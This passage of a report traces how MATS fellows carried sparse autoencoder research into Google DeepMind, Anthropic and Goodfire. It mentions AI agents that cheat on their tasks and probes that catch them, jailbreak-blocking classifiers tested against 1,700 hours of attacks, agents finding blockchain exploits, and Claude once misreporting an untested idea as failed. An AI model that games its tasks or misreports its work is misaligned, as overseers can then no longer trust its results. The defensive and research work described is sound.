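This mattered because mentors had little time. In winter 2023–24, 95% of them said taking on one more fellow would slow their own projects, and the typical fellow got about two hours a week of their mentor's attention. Nanda's advice to beginners also fits the explanation. He tells them to start with skills that give quick feedback, such as writing and debugging experiments, and to put off learning to come up with good ideas, which takes months. Until then, he suggests getting an idea from a mentor or extending an existing paper. A new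 SAE variant suits this advice well because the problem, the code and the results to beat already exist.

Nanda recommends interpretability in general to newcomers for its quick feedback and modest computing needs, so those advantages don't by themselves explain why fellows chose SAEs. Linear probes are simpler and need less computing power, and fellows could have spent 2024 on those. Nanda gave a different reason in 2025, when he looked back on the many papers, including some of his own, that made small changes to SAEs or tried them on a new task. He said these papers had made sense while SAEs looked as if they might transform the field and each paper taught researchers something new.

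Mentors also strongly influenced what fellows worked on. In summer 2023, about a quarter of fellows had complete control over their research direction. Another quarter chose from a list or were assigned a project, and the rest were somewhere in between. One critic commented on the winter 2023–24 retrospective that MATS shapes fellows' interests by choosing both the mentors and the fellows, and that it had too many interpretability mentors. The short format made SAE projects possible, but they became so common mainly because mentors believed in the method.

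### What employers asked for

There were few jobs to apply for. In April 2024, Chris Olah and four colleagues estimated in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions. Anthropic's team had 17 people and had hired ten during 2023. About 44% of the 63 MATS fellows in the winter 2023–24 round, or roughly 28 people, worked on interpretability. That round alone was therefore training more than half as many people as the whole field employed. Anthropic planned to keep hiring, but most fellows could not count on a place there.

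Anthropic advertised two kinds of job that spring. For the research job, *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, it wanted a strong record of scientific research in any field and some work on interpretability. It also wanted people who both designed experiments and wrote code, and who liked writing up their results even when an experiment found nothing. A fellowship project could supply the interpretability work in a few months. This was most useful to someone who already had a research record, such as a physicist with a doctorate, while an undergraduate with one SAE paper had a weaker case.

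For the engineering job, experience in software engineering mattered more than an SAE project. In *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic wrote that *Towards Monosemanticity* had turned superposition from an open research question into "primarily an engineering challenge", so it needed people who could collect and analyse activations on a large scale and train models across many GPUs. Applicants had to have significant software engineering experience, but they only had to want to learn more about interpretability.

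The researcher job paid $280,000 to $600,000 a year, and the engineer job paid $280,000 to $520,000. In later adverts, Anthropic offered $315,000 to $560,000 for either job.

Google DeepMind also cared about engineering. Nanda, who leads its mechanistic interpretability team, wrote in 2025 that weak engineering was one of the most common reasons for turning down researchers who otherwise looked promising. A fellow can write a good paper with short scripts that nobody else needs to read, but a company researcher has to work in a large codebase shared with hundreds of colleagues. Nanda still considered public research the best credential because it is hard to fake. He trusted references much less, unless he knew the writer or understood how frank people in that place tend to be.

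In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They said they relied more on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on a reference from a colleague whose judgement they trusted, than on interviews, credentials or even publications. This was because organisations had too few senior staff to supervise beginners, so they were afraid of choosing badly and looked for recruits who needed little help. Ordinary academic references were little use because, as one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant. Fellows whose mentors are well known in the field therefore have a big advantage.

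MATS benefits from the idea that employers need fellowships, and it published a summary of impressions from the interviews, not a count of answers. But it did report some criticism of its own programme. Several organisations thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. A fellowship paper is also weak evidence of independence, because the mentor may have chosen the problem and stopped the fellow from wasting a month on a dead end. Some employers would have preferred four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

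Mentors who worked at a lab could avoid much of this uncertainty because they would know which ideas had come from the fellow. In the discussion of the winter 2023–24 retrospective, a MATS team member pointed out that senior researchers on safety teams could hire people they had worked with for up to six and a half months, including the extension.

### What an SAE project shows now

A routine SAE paper helps a candidate less than it did in 2024. Nanda told applicants in 2025 that SAEs were useful, but that people easily wasted effort on them when a simpler method would work as well or better. He described small refinements to SAEs as a fad that was ending. He still encouraged people to use SAEs when they did not know what they were looking for in a model, or to work on deeper faults in the method, as the work on Matryoshka SAEs had done. His reading list for beginners includes learning to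 use an SAE but not to train one. MATS now says on its page *Neel Nanda* that he does less basic science and more work on practical safety problems, such as monitoring AI systems for harmful behaviour.

Fellows still work on SAEs. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included turn-averaged SAEs, a new type from the company's own fellows programme. But AI can now do much of the work that used to go into designing a new SAE. David Chanin, a MATS fellow who had led the work on feature absorption, left Claude running overnight and described the experiment in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026).

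Chanin used a benchmark he had built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. It contains artificial activations made from about 16,000 known features, some of which tend to occur together or are special cases of others. *SynthSAEBench* argues that tests on real language models are often too noisy to show which SAE design is better. The F1 score measures how closely a latent's activity matches the presence of its feature, counting both false alarms and missed cases. If a feature is present in 100 inputs and its latent is active on 100 inputs, 88 of them correct, the score is 0.88.

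That was also the average score of the best existing design, a Matryoshka SAE. Chanin gave Claude Opus 4.6 a file of instructions and ran it in a loop. Each time, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and wrote a report. Training took about 20 minutes on one GPU. The score rose to 0.95 on the first night and, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, reached 0.97 within a day after that, matching a linear probe. Chanin had not thought an SAE could do this.

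Some of the improvements came from options already in Chanin's code or from ideas he had suggested. The one that impressed him most came from a 2010 paper that Claude found by itself. A normal SAE calculates its latents in one step. LISTA, the method in the paper, repeatedly corrects them using the difference between the reconstruction and the activation.

The toy network with three features in a plane shows why this can help. When two features of size 1 were active together, the SAE gave both latents a value of 0.5, so the reconstruction was half the correct size. Passing the missing half through the encoder adds 0.25 to both, bringing them to 0.75. Another pass brings them to 0.875, and they keep getting closer to 1. Claude's version adds only part of the correction each time, and Chanin found that more than three passes made the results worse.

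Claude also made mistakes that a supervisor had to catch. It once said an idea had failed when a bug had kept the code from testing it. It tended to keep building on its first successes and needed a push to try something different. Chanin compared it to a very fast and clever master's student who needs some guidance.

He has not been able to show that the new design works better on real language models. LISTA seemed to fail on them at the setting that had worked on the artificial data, and at gentler settings he couldn't distinguish its effect from noise. It is cheap to come up with a new SAE, but testing a single change properly can cost more than $1,000 in computing.

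A commenter warned that an AI system can try so many ideas that some will raise the score by luck, and recommended checking the winners on data kept aside. Chanin agreed that much of the apparent progress in this kind of automated research is probably noise, perhaps including some of his own. He planned to test the design on artificial models with a range of properties.

A higher benchmark score is therefore no longer good evidence that a candidate can invent and build a new SAE. Chanin was surprised by how little effort his experiment took. Two weeks earlier, another researcher had set AI agents the same task and reached 0.989 with a different method. This is not limited to SAEs. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their AI agents did better than human researchers at training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, another problem with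 a clear score. The team did part of that work in Anthropic's fellows programme.

Chanin's project is still good evidence of his own ability because he helped design a benchmark on which a better score is meaningful, noticed when Claude's conclusions were wrong, and did not claim that the results carried over to language models. The people MATS interviewed were looking for similar qualities. They said experienced engineers get more out of AI agents because they recognise badly designed code, while beginners often accept it. Most organisations still wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of research, but they expected to need fewer junior staff for this within two to five years.

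Nanda encourages applicants to use AI in their research task because he wants to see how well they would work with the tools they would have in practice. He can then watch those he accepts for months. An employer who sees only a stranger's finished SAE paper has a harder time telling how much of the thinking was the stranger's own. Automation is therefore likely to make a trusted mentor's reference more valuable and to hurt candidates who don't have one.

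## Fellows hired by Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Neel Nanda supervised fellows at MATS and also led the Google DeepMind team that might hire them, so he did not need a reference for them. By December 2025, two of his former fellows and probably a third were working there. Anthropic's interpretability team also hired former fellows, but it had no such close link with one mentor. Anthropic has also run its own fellowship since early 2025, and more than 35% of the program's past fellows have joined the company.

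Few of these researchers say what month they changed jobs. An author list shows that someone had joined a team by a certain date, but some lists include people who had already left. Several moves can be dated only to a range of months.

### Conmy, McDougall and Engels

Before he became a fellow, Arthur Conmy had worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and co-written a 2022 interpretability paper on how GPT-2 Small identifies the indirect object of a sentence. An older version of his website lists MATS, independent research and an internship at Conjecture, all in 2023. He started at Google DeepMind the same year. His project with Nanda, which came out that October, explained an attention head that makes the model less likely to repeat an earlier word, rather than studying SAEs.

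On his current website, Conmy also dates his first piece on SAEs, which gave advice on training them for one-layer models, to 2023. In April 2024 he was joint first author of Google DeepMind's paper on Gated SAEs. He seems to have taken up the method at about the time he changed jobs. He could have learned about it at MATS, at Google DeepMind, or at Conjecture, which had published the early report by Sharkey's team.

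He has since moved away from SAEs. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, he was one of the core engineers who first added probes to Gemini, Google's main AI model. By June 2026 he was working on Gemini's post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned to predict text.

Callum McDougall shared first authorship of the attention-head paper with Conmy and Cody Rushing. MATS lists Rushing as an alumnus, so McDougall was probably a fellow on the same project, though he doesn't mention this in his short biography. He writes there that he founded ARENA, a four-to-five-week course in engineering skills for AI safety. He also spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team and now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind.

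He must have joined Anthropic before 21 May 2024, when the company published a paper with his name on it, so his six months there ended by about November. He had joined Google DeepMind by March 2025, when a team update named him. *Circuit Tracing* and *Progress on Attention* by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, both published by Anthropic in 2025, also list him, presumably for work he did before he left. He was later first author of the technical paper on Gemma Scope 2. If he was Nanda's fellow, he worked for a competitor before joining his mentor's team.

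Josh Engels was a PhD student in Max Tegmark's group at MIT. MATS names him as its fellow on a 2025 paper by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind. The team tested whether SAE latents help to train probes when there are few examples, very few examples of one class, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAE probes sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

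Engels was not an author of the March 2025 update but was the second author of a Google DeepMind post that December, so he probably joined in between. MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)* describes him as a research scientist who works on post-training and on stress tests of alignment. One of his first papers there, in January 2026, was on probes for Gemini. He is a poor example of a fellow who carried SAEs into industry, because his fellowship paper was evidence against using them for a common task and the team that hired him had already been working on them for more than a year.

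Two other members of the team are harder to classify. Rajamanoharan was lead author of the Gated SAE paper and has helped supervise fellows' projects, but has no known fellowship. Bilal Chughtai worked at Apollo Research when Sharkey and colleagues published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in January 2025, and had joined Google DeepMind by that December. On its page for that paper, MATS lists only Joseph Miller as a fellow. Chughtai may still have been one, because the page also doesn't mark Conmy, Joseph Bloom or Jesse Hoogland, who are MATS alumni and co-authors. MATS seems to credit people only for work they did as fellows, so while its paper pages are good evidence that someone was a fellow, they can't reliably show that someone wasn't.

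### Former fellows on the team's author lists

*GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* lists the team's two general progress reports and their authors. In December 2025, the team explained a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post with eight authors according to *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*.

| Publication | Authors | Former MATS fellows |
|---|---|---|
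| First progress update, April 2024 | 7 | Conmy |
| Second progress update, March 2025 | 8 | Conmy, McDougall (inferred) |
| *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, December 2025 | 8 | Conmy, McDougall (inferred), Engels |

The share of former fellows rose from one in seven to three in eight, or four in eight if Chughtai was a former fellow. These numbers are small, and the lists may not include everyone on staff. Tom Lieberum, for instance, is on the first two lists but not the third, though he may still have been on staff.

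Four names appear on the later lists but not on the first: Rohin Shah, a senior safety researcher at the company, and McDougall, Engels and Chughtai. At least one of the last three, and probably two, had been among Nanda's fellows. By 2026 the three were doing a large part of the team's work and were the primary contributors to a paper written with colleagues elsewhere in the company.

Six of the seven authors on the April 2024 list had no known fellowship, and the Google DeepMind team was already publishing its own SAE designs. If MATS brought SAEs to the team at all, it did so mainly through Nanda's work with fellows, rather than by supplying most of the people who built the company's SAEs.

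### The mentor as employer

A fellowship works as a long trial period for Nanda's team. Nanda can see which experiments a fellow proposes, whether they notice flaws in their own results, and what they do when a promising idea fails. The fellow also learns what working with Nanda is like, so both sides know more than usual before any job offer.

This trial costs Google little because charitable funders paid for much of MATS, including the fellows' stipends. Most fellows publish something useful whether or not they get a job. Google contributes Nanda's time, although he also supervises fellows who go elsewhere. MATS says he has worked with about 60 fellows. A company that wanted to try out as many people itself would have to pay them, or persuade them to leave other jobs for a post that might last three months.

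A long collaboration with lab researchers doesn't guarantee a job, so not everyone who works with them should be treated as a likely recruit. Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski, who wrote the paper on attention outputs, published at least five pieces with both Conmy and Nanda in 2024, but neither was on the team's author lists in 2025. The lists don't show whether they applied.

The danger is that the team mostly considers people its leader, Nanda, already knows. He warns that the online phase of his selection process is hard to fit around a full-time job, and that its events are at awkward hours for anyone in Asia, though attendance is optional. Someone who can't take part may be just as good a researcher, but Nanda will know much less about them when he is hiring.

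Fellows who are hired can also go on to train and recruit others. Conmy, a former fellow, now mentors MATS fellows, as does Engels, and in early 2025 Conmy and Nanda wrote the team's advertisement for applied interpretability researchers.

The advertisement was open to anyone, and the team does hire people from outside MATS. Zhengxuan Wu went to work on interpretability at Google DeepMind after a PhD at Stanford. Stefan Heimersheim has a PhD in astronomy and worked at Apollo Research and then at FAR.AI, another AI safety organisation. According to his FAR.AI profile, *Stefan Heimersheim*, he left in February 2026 and now works at Google DeepMind. But Heimersheim had written a paper with Conmy in 2023, and both he and Chughtai were co-authors of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Conmy and Nanda. Having already worked with a member of the team seems to have been common among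 those it hired.

People who learn research from the same mentor may make the same mistakes. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and his colleagues write that they made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by judging SAEs on sparsity and reconstruction instead of on useful tasks. Several of his fellows had relied on the same two measures. But Nanda's influence did not stop Engels from reaching an unwelcome result as a fellow. Engels's paper on probes, which Nanda co-authored, helped expose the problem.

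The team's members also disagree about how much basic science to do, so they don't simply repeat Nanda's views. The worry about narrowing is reasonable, but testing it fairly would require knowing how many people from each background applied, and Google has not published those numbers.

### Hoagy Cunningham at Anthropic

Hoagy Cunningham is the clearest case of a fellow who took SAE expertise into a frontier lab. He was a MATS fellow when he and his colleagues published their paper in September 2023. By 21 May 2024, about eight months later, he was at Anthropic and had co-written *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) with 25 others. MATS doesn't name his mentor on its page for the 2023 paper.

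"Scaling Monosemanticity" applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents, one of which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and pictures. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done this work, because the model's weights were private.

The paper ends with an unusually detailed account of who did what. Cunningham, with help from Adly Templeton, ran the early tests of whether SAEs would work on Sonnet's residual stream as well as its MLP neurons. Anthropic's 2023 paper had studied neurons, while Cunningham's had mainly studied the residual stream. The team chose the residual stream for the final SAEs partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute. They also hoped to avoid some of the problems caused by features spread over several layers.

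Cunningham thus applied specific experience from his earlier project to a decision that mattered to Anthropic. This is stronger evidence that he brought expertise with him than a shared method in two papers would be. But Anthropic could have read his results without hiring him, and it might have tried the residual stream anyway.

He also analysed how complete the SAEs' features were, labelled features for that analysis, and helped build tools for viewing them. McDougall had a smaller part, doing early work on which features lie close together and refining a group of geographical features that Chris Olah had found.

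Much of the hardest work required skills that a fellow would not have learned from a few months with a small open model. Templeton split the SAE across many processors. Jonathan Marcus wrote a system for shuffling huge numbers of activations and built much of the software that ran the team's linked computing jobs. Tom Conerly, Templeton, Trenton Bricken and Marcus ran most of the experiments that improved the training method. Cunningham brought useful knowledge to the project, but Anthropic did not need him to start it, because it had made larger SAEs a priority after its own 2023 paper.

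Cunningham later worked on preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), published in January 2025, described separate AI models that screen conversations for such attempts. Cunningham co-wrote it as a member of what Anthropic called its Safeguards Research Team. He also co-wrote *Circuit Tracing* that year, so he either worked on both subjects for a time or received credit for earlier interpretability work. He probably began moving to safeguards research in late 2024.

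Running a second model as a classifier on every conversation takes a lot of computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for ways to reuse the main model's calculations instead in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Linear probes on the main model's activations did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, with almost no extra computation. Another method, which retrained only the main model's last layer, did better than a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size.

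Cunningham was then first author of *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the next version of the system. The new version combined probes with ordinary classifiers and used a fortieth of the compute of a simpler design. It refused only 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a jailbreak that drew answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

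None of these detectors needs an SAE. Cunningham had spent 2023 looking for features without labels, but a jailbreak detector has a known target, so a probe trained on labelled examples is simpler. His experience with activations was still useful after he stopped using SAEs, the method he was known for.

### Other alumni at Anthropic

Wes Gurnee took longer to reach Anthropic's interpretability team. He was a fellow under Nanda in winter 2022–23, when he worked on ways to extract concepts from superposition. According to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*, he then finished his PhD at MIT and joined Anthropic. He was the fourth author of *Circuit Tracing* in 2025. His fellowship ended before the first two big SAE papers came out, so he did not learn the method from them as a fellow. He also did years of research between the fellowship and the job, which makes it hard to credit the fellowship for his hiring.

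*Circuit Tracing*, which the start-up Goodfire cites in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, has 27 authors. Gurnee, Cunningham and probably McDougall are former fellows, or about one in nine, compared with three in eight on Google DeepMind's post from the same year. This count may miss some alumni. Anthropic's list also includes engineers who built infrastructure, which interpretability fellowships were never meant to train people to do. Even so, former fellows seem to have been a much smaller part of Anthropic's interpretability team than of Google DeepMind's.

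Subhash Kantamneni, first author of the paper with Engels, doesn't belong in the count. MATS names only Engels as its fellow on that paper. In April 2025, SCAI's *Subhash Kantamneni* (2025), a profile for a Singapore conference on AI, described him as a master's student at MIT who had been admitted to a PhD program at Berkeley. The profile doesn't establish that he held a fellowship or worked at Anthropic.

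Other alumni joined Anthropic's alignment teams, which study how to make models behave as intended and how to detect when they don't. MATS gives three examples:

- Nina Panickssery was a fellow in summer 2023 under Evan Hubinger. She wrote a paper on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations, and then became a research scientist at Anthropic.
- Johannes Treutlein was a fellow under Hubinger in summer 2022, started a PhD at Berkeley, and has worked on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic since 2024.
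- Dan Valentine, whose mentor was Ethan Perez, works on methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that are hard for people to check.

In these cases the mentor was often the link to the employer, as Nanda was at Google DeepMind. Hubinger mentored Treutlein while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. He later moved to Anthropic and led its stress-testing team, which Treutlein joined. Perez also worked at Anthropic. None of the three had written a fellowship paper on SAEs, so SAE experience was not the only route from MATS to the company.

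Sam Marks was a fellow in summer 2022 and then did postdoctoral research on interpretability under David Bau. In 2024, about two years after his fellowship, he led one of the first studies to trace how SAE latents affect one another inside a language model. MATS's *Sam Marks* now lists him as the leader of Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, which works on honesty and on auditing models for hidden problems. Counting only the interpretability team would therefore miss him, although he knows SAEs well.

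None of these alumni appears to work on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model.

MATS also has a group of mentors from Anthropic, who offer fellows a choice of projects. These fellows often receive money and supervision to finish their papers after the programme. MATS reports, without giving numbers, that they often go on to long-term jobs at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI.

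### Anthropic's own fellowship

Anthropic announced the Anthropic Fellows Program in December 2024. The company had worked with outside researchers on about a dozen projects in the previous year and wanted to do so more regularly. The first round had places for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025. They would work full-time with Anthropic researchers for six months without becoming employees, and Anthropic wanted each of them to produce a paper as first or joint first author.

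Anthropic has changed the length of its fellowship several times. One advertisement offered about two months, with four more for fellows whose progress and performance were good enough. This made the first two months an explicit trial, after which Anthropic could end a fellowship without dismissing anyone. The programme now lasts four months. Fellows earn $3,850 a week (Built In, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*), about three times the MATS stipend. Over a full year that would come to about $200,000, well below the $315,000 at which Anthropic's salaries for interpretability researchers have started. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing.

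Mentors propose the projects and fellows choose among them, as at MATS, but every mentor works for Anthropic, which may later hire the fellow. Anthropic can try out a fellow on a problem its staff care about, and the fellow can learn how the company does research before applying for a permanent job.

The turn-averaged SAEs that came out of the programme in June 2026 closely fit the needs of Anthropic's researchers, who use SAEs to study conversations in which a model behaves badly. An ordinary SAE gives a separate set of latents for every token, so even a short conversation can produce thousands of values to look through, many of them about grammar or word choice. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson instead averaged the residual stream over each message and trained an SAE on the averages.

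They tested it on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Anthropic reports that Claude preferred the new latents as a complete description of a message 77% of the time. But the new latents were worse for telling messages apart. Claude picked the right message out of ten 74% of the time using them, compared with 95% using ordinary latents, which often reflect exact words. The method suits quick overviews of many conversations, which the team needed.

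By autumn 2026, more than 200 people had taken part in the programme, and it had become a major hiring route for Anthropic. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past rounds later joined it full-time to work on AI safety. If 150 of the 200 had finished by then, that would be more than 50 people, nearly three times the size of the whole interpretability team in May 2024. MATS mentors thought in early 2024 that 41% of their fellows could get an offer from a safety team at some lab, whereas Anthropic's figure counts only fellows who took jobs at Anthropic.

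The 35% figure doesn't show how many fellows would have joined Anthropic without the programme. Anthropic chooses its fellows and probably picks many it would have considered hiring anyway. Anthropic doesn't break the figure down by team, so the number who went into interpretability is unknown.

Alwin Peng may be an early hire. Anthropic credits an unnamed fellow with a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples, which matches a paper that Peng and colleagues published in November 2024. That was before the programme's first round, so Peng's case probably belongs to the outside collaborations that led to the programme. Peng went on to co-write all three of Cunningham's papers on classifiers and was at Anthropic by January 2026, when *Constitutional Classifiers++* came out.

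Some people have been both Anthropic fellows and MATS fellows. Both organisations list a 2025 project in which AI agents found ways to steal $4.6 million from blockchain programs, and MATS describes it as a joint project of the two fellowships. Adding Anthropic's hires to those MATS reports would therefore count some people twice.

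## Goodfire and other interpretability startups

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that sells tools for understanding and changing AI models. Its founders came from a recruiting start-up and Google DeepMind, and MATS alumni seem to have joined mainly as the company grew. Former fellows would have been obvious hires, since Goodfire built its first products on SAEs in 2024.

### The founders

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024. Ho had started RippleMatch, which uses AI to match people with jobs, in 2016. Balsam was its founding engineer and later its head of AI, according to *Goodfire*, a profile by South Park Commons, one of Goodfire's investors. Contrary Research, part of a venture capital firm, reports that both men left RippleMatch in 2023 because they had come to see reducing AI risks as the most important problem to work on. Balsam had found it hard to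 build products on models whose workings he couldn't see, and he took a break from work to catch up on AI research. In December 2023, Ho argued on LessWrong that companies could grow much faster than non-profits and so bring new money into AI safety.

McGrath, the experienced researcher among the three founders, had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team and left Google in March 2024 to work out what to do next. He could have learned about SAEs there, since Google DeepMind's paper on Gated SAEs came out the month after he left. None of the three founders is known to have held an AI safety fellowship.

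### The first products

In September 2024, the company released a chat window connected to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Users could see which latents had most influenced a reply, turn them up or down and get a new reply. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains how it worked. McGrath and his colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream at layer 19. They used an ordinary ReLU encoder and sparsity penalty, with settings taken from an update by Anthropic. They avoided TopK and JumpReLU because some latents in those SAEs seemed to activate on far too many inputs, and finding out why would have delayed the release.

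The choice of training text mattered more. SAEs trained on web pages produced interesting latents, but these were less useful for steering a chat. The team suspected that many latents controlling the style of a reply are active on special tokens that appear only in chats, so they trained the SAE on activations from a public collection of a million real conversations.

Steering with an SAE takes one addition. The activation x is the SAE's reconstruction plus whatever the SAE missed. If a user changes latent i and everything else stays the same, the model continues with:

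```
steered x = x + (new f_i − old f_i) · d_i
```

Here f_i is the value of the latent and d_i is its decoder direction. If the latent is at 2 and the user sets it to 5, the model's activation moves three units along d_i. The part the SAE missed is still in x, so steering doesn't cause the loss of accuracy that comes from replacing an activation with its reconstruction. Users could also choose negative values, which a ReLU encoder never produces, to push the activation away from a feature.

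The team chose which latents to show by estimating how much each one had helped the model choose its next token. They took the score the model gave that token, subtracted the average score of all tokens, and calculated how a small change in each latent would alter the result. Subtracting the average hides latents that raise the score of every token equally.

Claude wrote the labels for the latents after reading text that activated them. In the harder of two checks, a language model received one label and four pieces of text and had to pick the text that matched the label. The other three texts came from latents with similar labels. The labels were weakest for some of the most influential latents. These were often active on punctuation or special tokens, and Claude tended to describe the token itself rather than what the latent stored about the preceding text.

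Steering some latents reliably changed the reply, while steering others that looked very similar did almost nothing. The team thought the features behind the ineffective latents might be spread over several layers, so that changing layer 19 reached only part of them. They also found "echo" latents that respond to similar inputs. The sparsity penalty doesn't prevent these, because two latents at 0.5 add the same amount to the penalty as one at 1. Turning up one echo was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing the behaviour often meant turning down several.

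Ember followed on 23 December and let other companies use the same technique in their own software. Goodfire ran Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B on its own servers, and customers could search for latents, read their values and use them to steer the models. In one demonstration, the software increased a latent for refusing requests when it detected signs of a jailbreak. In another, a simple classifier used three latents, including one for "gradual improvement", to label financial news as good or bad, and was right 75% of the time. Contrary Research gives the price as $1.90 per million tokens for the larger model and $0.35 for the smaller.

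On the same day, Goodfire published *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. It released the SAEs for both models on 10 January 2025. Until then, researchers who couldn't afford to train an SAE on a 70-billion-parameter model had mostly worked with much smaller models.

### Who wrote the early releases

Eight people are named as authors of the four releases.

| Release | Date | Authors |
|---|---|---|
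| Llama 3 preview | September 2024 | McGrath, Balsam, Myra Deng, Ho |
| *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* | December 2024 | McGrath, Balsam, Liv Gorton, Murat Cubuktepe, Deng |
| Ember | December 2024 | Balsam, Deng, Nam Nguyen, Gorton, Thariq Shihipar |
| Open SAEs for Llama | January 2025 | Balsam, McGrath, Gorton, Nguyen, Deng |

Like the founders, Deng came from outside the fellowships. She previously worked at the hedge fund Two Sigma and is now Goodfire's head of product. It isn't clear from the releases how Gorton, Cubuktepe, Nguyen and Shihipar entered the field, so one or more of them may have been fellows. Of the four people whose careers are known, Ho, Balsam and Deng came from ordinary technology and finance jobs, and the fourth had led research at a frontier lab.

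The company could therefore learn to use SAEs from publications, without needing a former fellow. The write-up of the Llama 3 preview cites Conjecture's 2022 report, the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* as its main sources on SAEs.

Fellows' research also influenced later products. In 2025, Goodfire trained BatchTopK SAEs on Evo 2, a model of DNA built by the non-profit Arc Institute. Some latents matched known parts of the genome, such as the boundaries between protein-coding and non-coding stretches of a gene. That May, Goodfire used another BatchTopK SAE in Paint with Ember, which lets people make pictures by placing features on a canvas. The SAE had found 10,240 features in an image model, and a user could put the one for "Bitcoin logo" in a chosen square.

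Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask designed BatchTopK as MATS fellows, although Contrary Research describes it as Goodfire's own architecture. Goodfire had money to spend and chose the fellows' design over its own earlier one, which is better evidence of the fellowships' scientific value than a citation. As far as is known, Goodfire learned of the design without hiring either of them.

### Later hires

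Lee Sharkey, who led the 2022 report and supervised the 2023 paper, is the best-known SAE researcher to have joined Goodfire. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, he worked on SAEs as a research engineer at Conjecture, then co-founded Apollo Research and was its chief strategy officer. He is now a principal investigator at Goodfire. Lucius Bushnaq, who has a PhD in physics, also moved to Goodfire from Apollo, where he was on the interpretability team. MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq* describes him as a research scientist at Goodfire. Neither biography mentions a fellowship.

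MATS still had an indirect part in their careers because it helped create Apollo, which employed SAE researchers. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is a former MATS fellow who worked on interpretability, and he has said that Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS. Apollo Research (2024) reported that its interpretability team published three papers in its first year, including the one on end-to-end SAEs. Goodfire later hired from Apollo.

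Hobbhahn is well placed to judge what made Apollo possible, so his statement is unusually good evidence of a counterfactual effect on the organisation. It is much weaker evidence of one on Sharkey, who did his first SAE work at Conjecture before Apollo existed and could probably have continued it somewhere else.

Michael Pearce had worked more closely with SAE fellows, though it is unclear whether he was ever one himself. He co-wrote the paper with Leask, Bussmann and Sharkey that split a latent for Einstein into simpler ones. At Goodfire he works on scientific discovery, including research on Evo 2.

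Deng gave the most direct evidence about MATS in Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a February 2026 podcast interview. She recommended the program to newcomers and said "a lot of our full-time staff" had been through it. Her colleague Mark Bissell, one of about the first ten employees, said the company now had more than 40.

Deng had been there almost from the start and would have known most of her colleagues, so her remark deserves some weight. But she gave no number or names, and in a company of that size "a lot" might mean eight people or twenty. She also didn't say whether these people had worked on SAEs or even on interpretability, though the conversation was about how to get into that field.

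Goodfire's website instead mentions founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, professors on leave, and engineers from companies such as Palantir, where Bissell used to work, but no fellowships. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company trying to attract customers has more reason to advertise a professor than someone who spent three months at MATS, even if it employs more former fellows than professors.

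Goodfire's research staff has changed a great deal since 2024. Its 2026 paper *Models know when they're reward hacking* has 18 authors, and only McGrath is also named on any of the four early releases, so the early author lists are a poor guide to who works there now. The paper uses probes to catch AI agents that cheat on their tasks, which required understanding activations more than knowing how to train an SAE.

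Goodfire had learned from its customers that SAEs were not always the best tool. It first built detectors for hallucinations, harmful requests and private data by training classifiers on SAE latents. Deng said that probes on the raw activations did better in many cases, much as Engels and his colleagues had found. An exception was a system for Rakuten, a large Japanese online retailer that needed to remove customers' private details from English and Japanese text. Rakuten could not let Goodfire train on real customer data, so the team trained on artificial examples, and classifiers built on SAE latents performed best on real messages. Deng thought this was because the training data was noisy.

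She also said that steering through the first API had worked less well than prompting or fine-tuning a model. By February 2026, Goodfire had withdrawn the SAE demo and the API, and much of its research was about what should come after SAEs.

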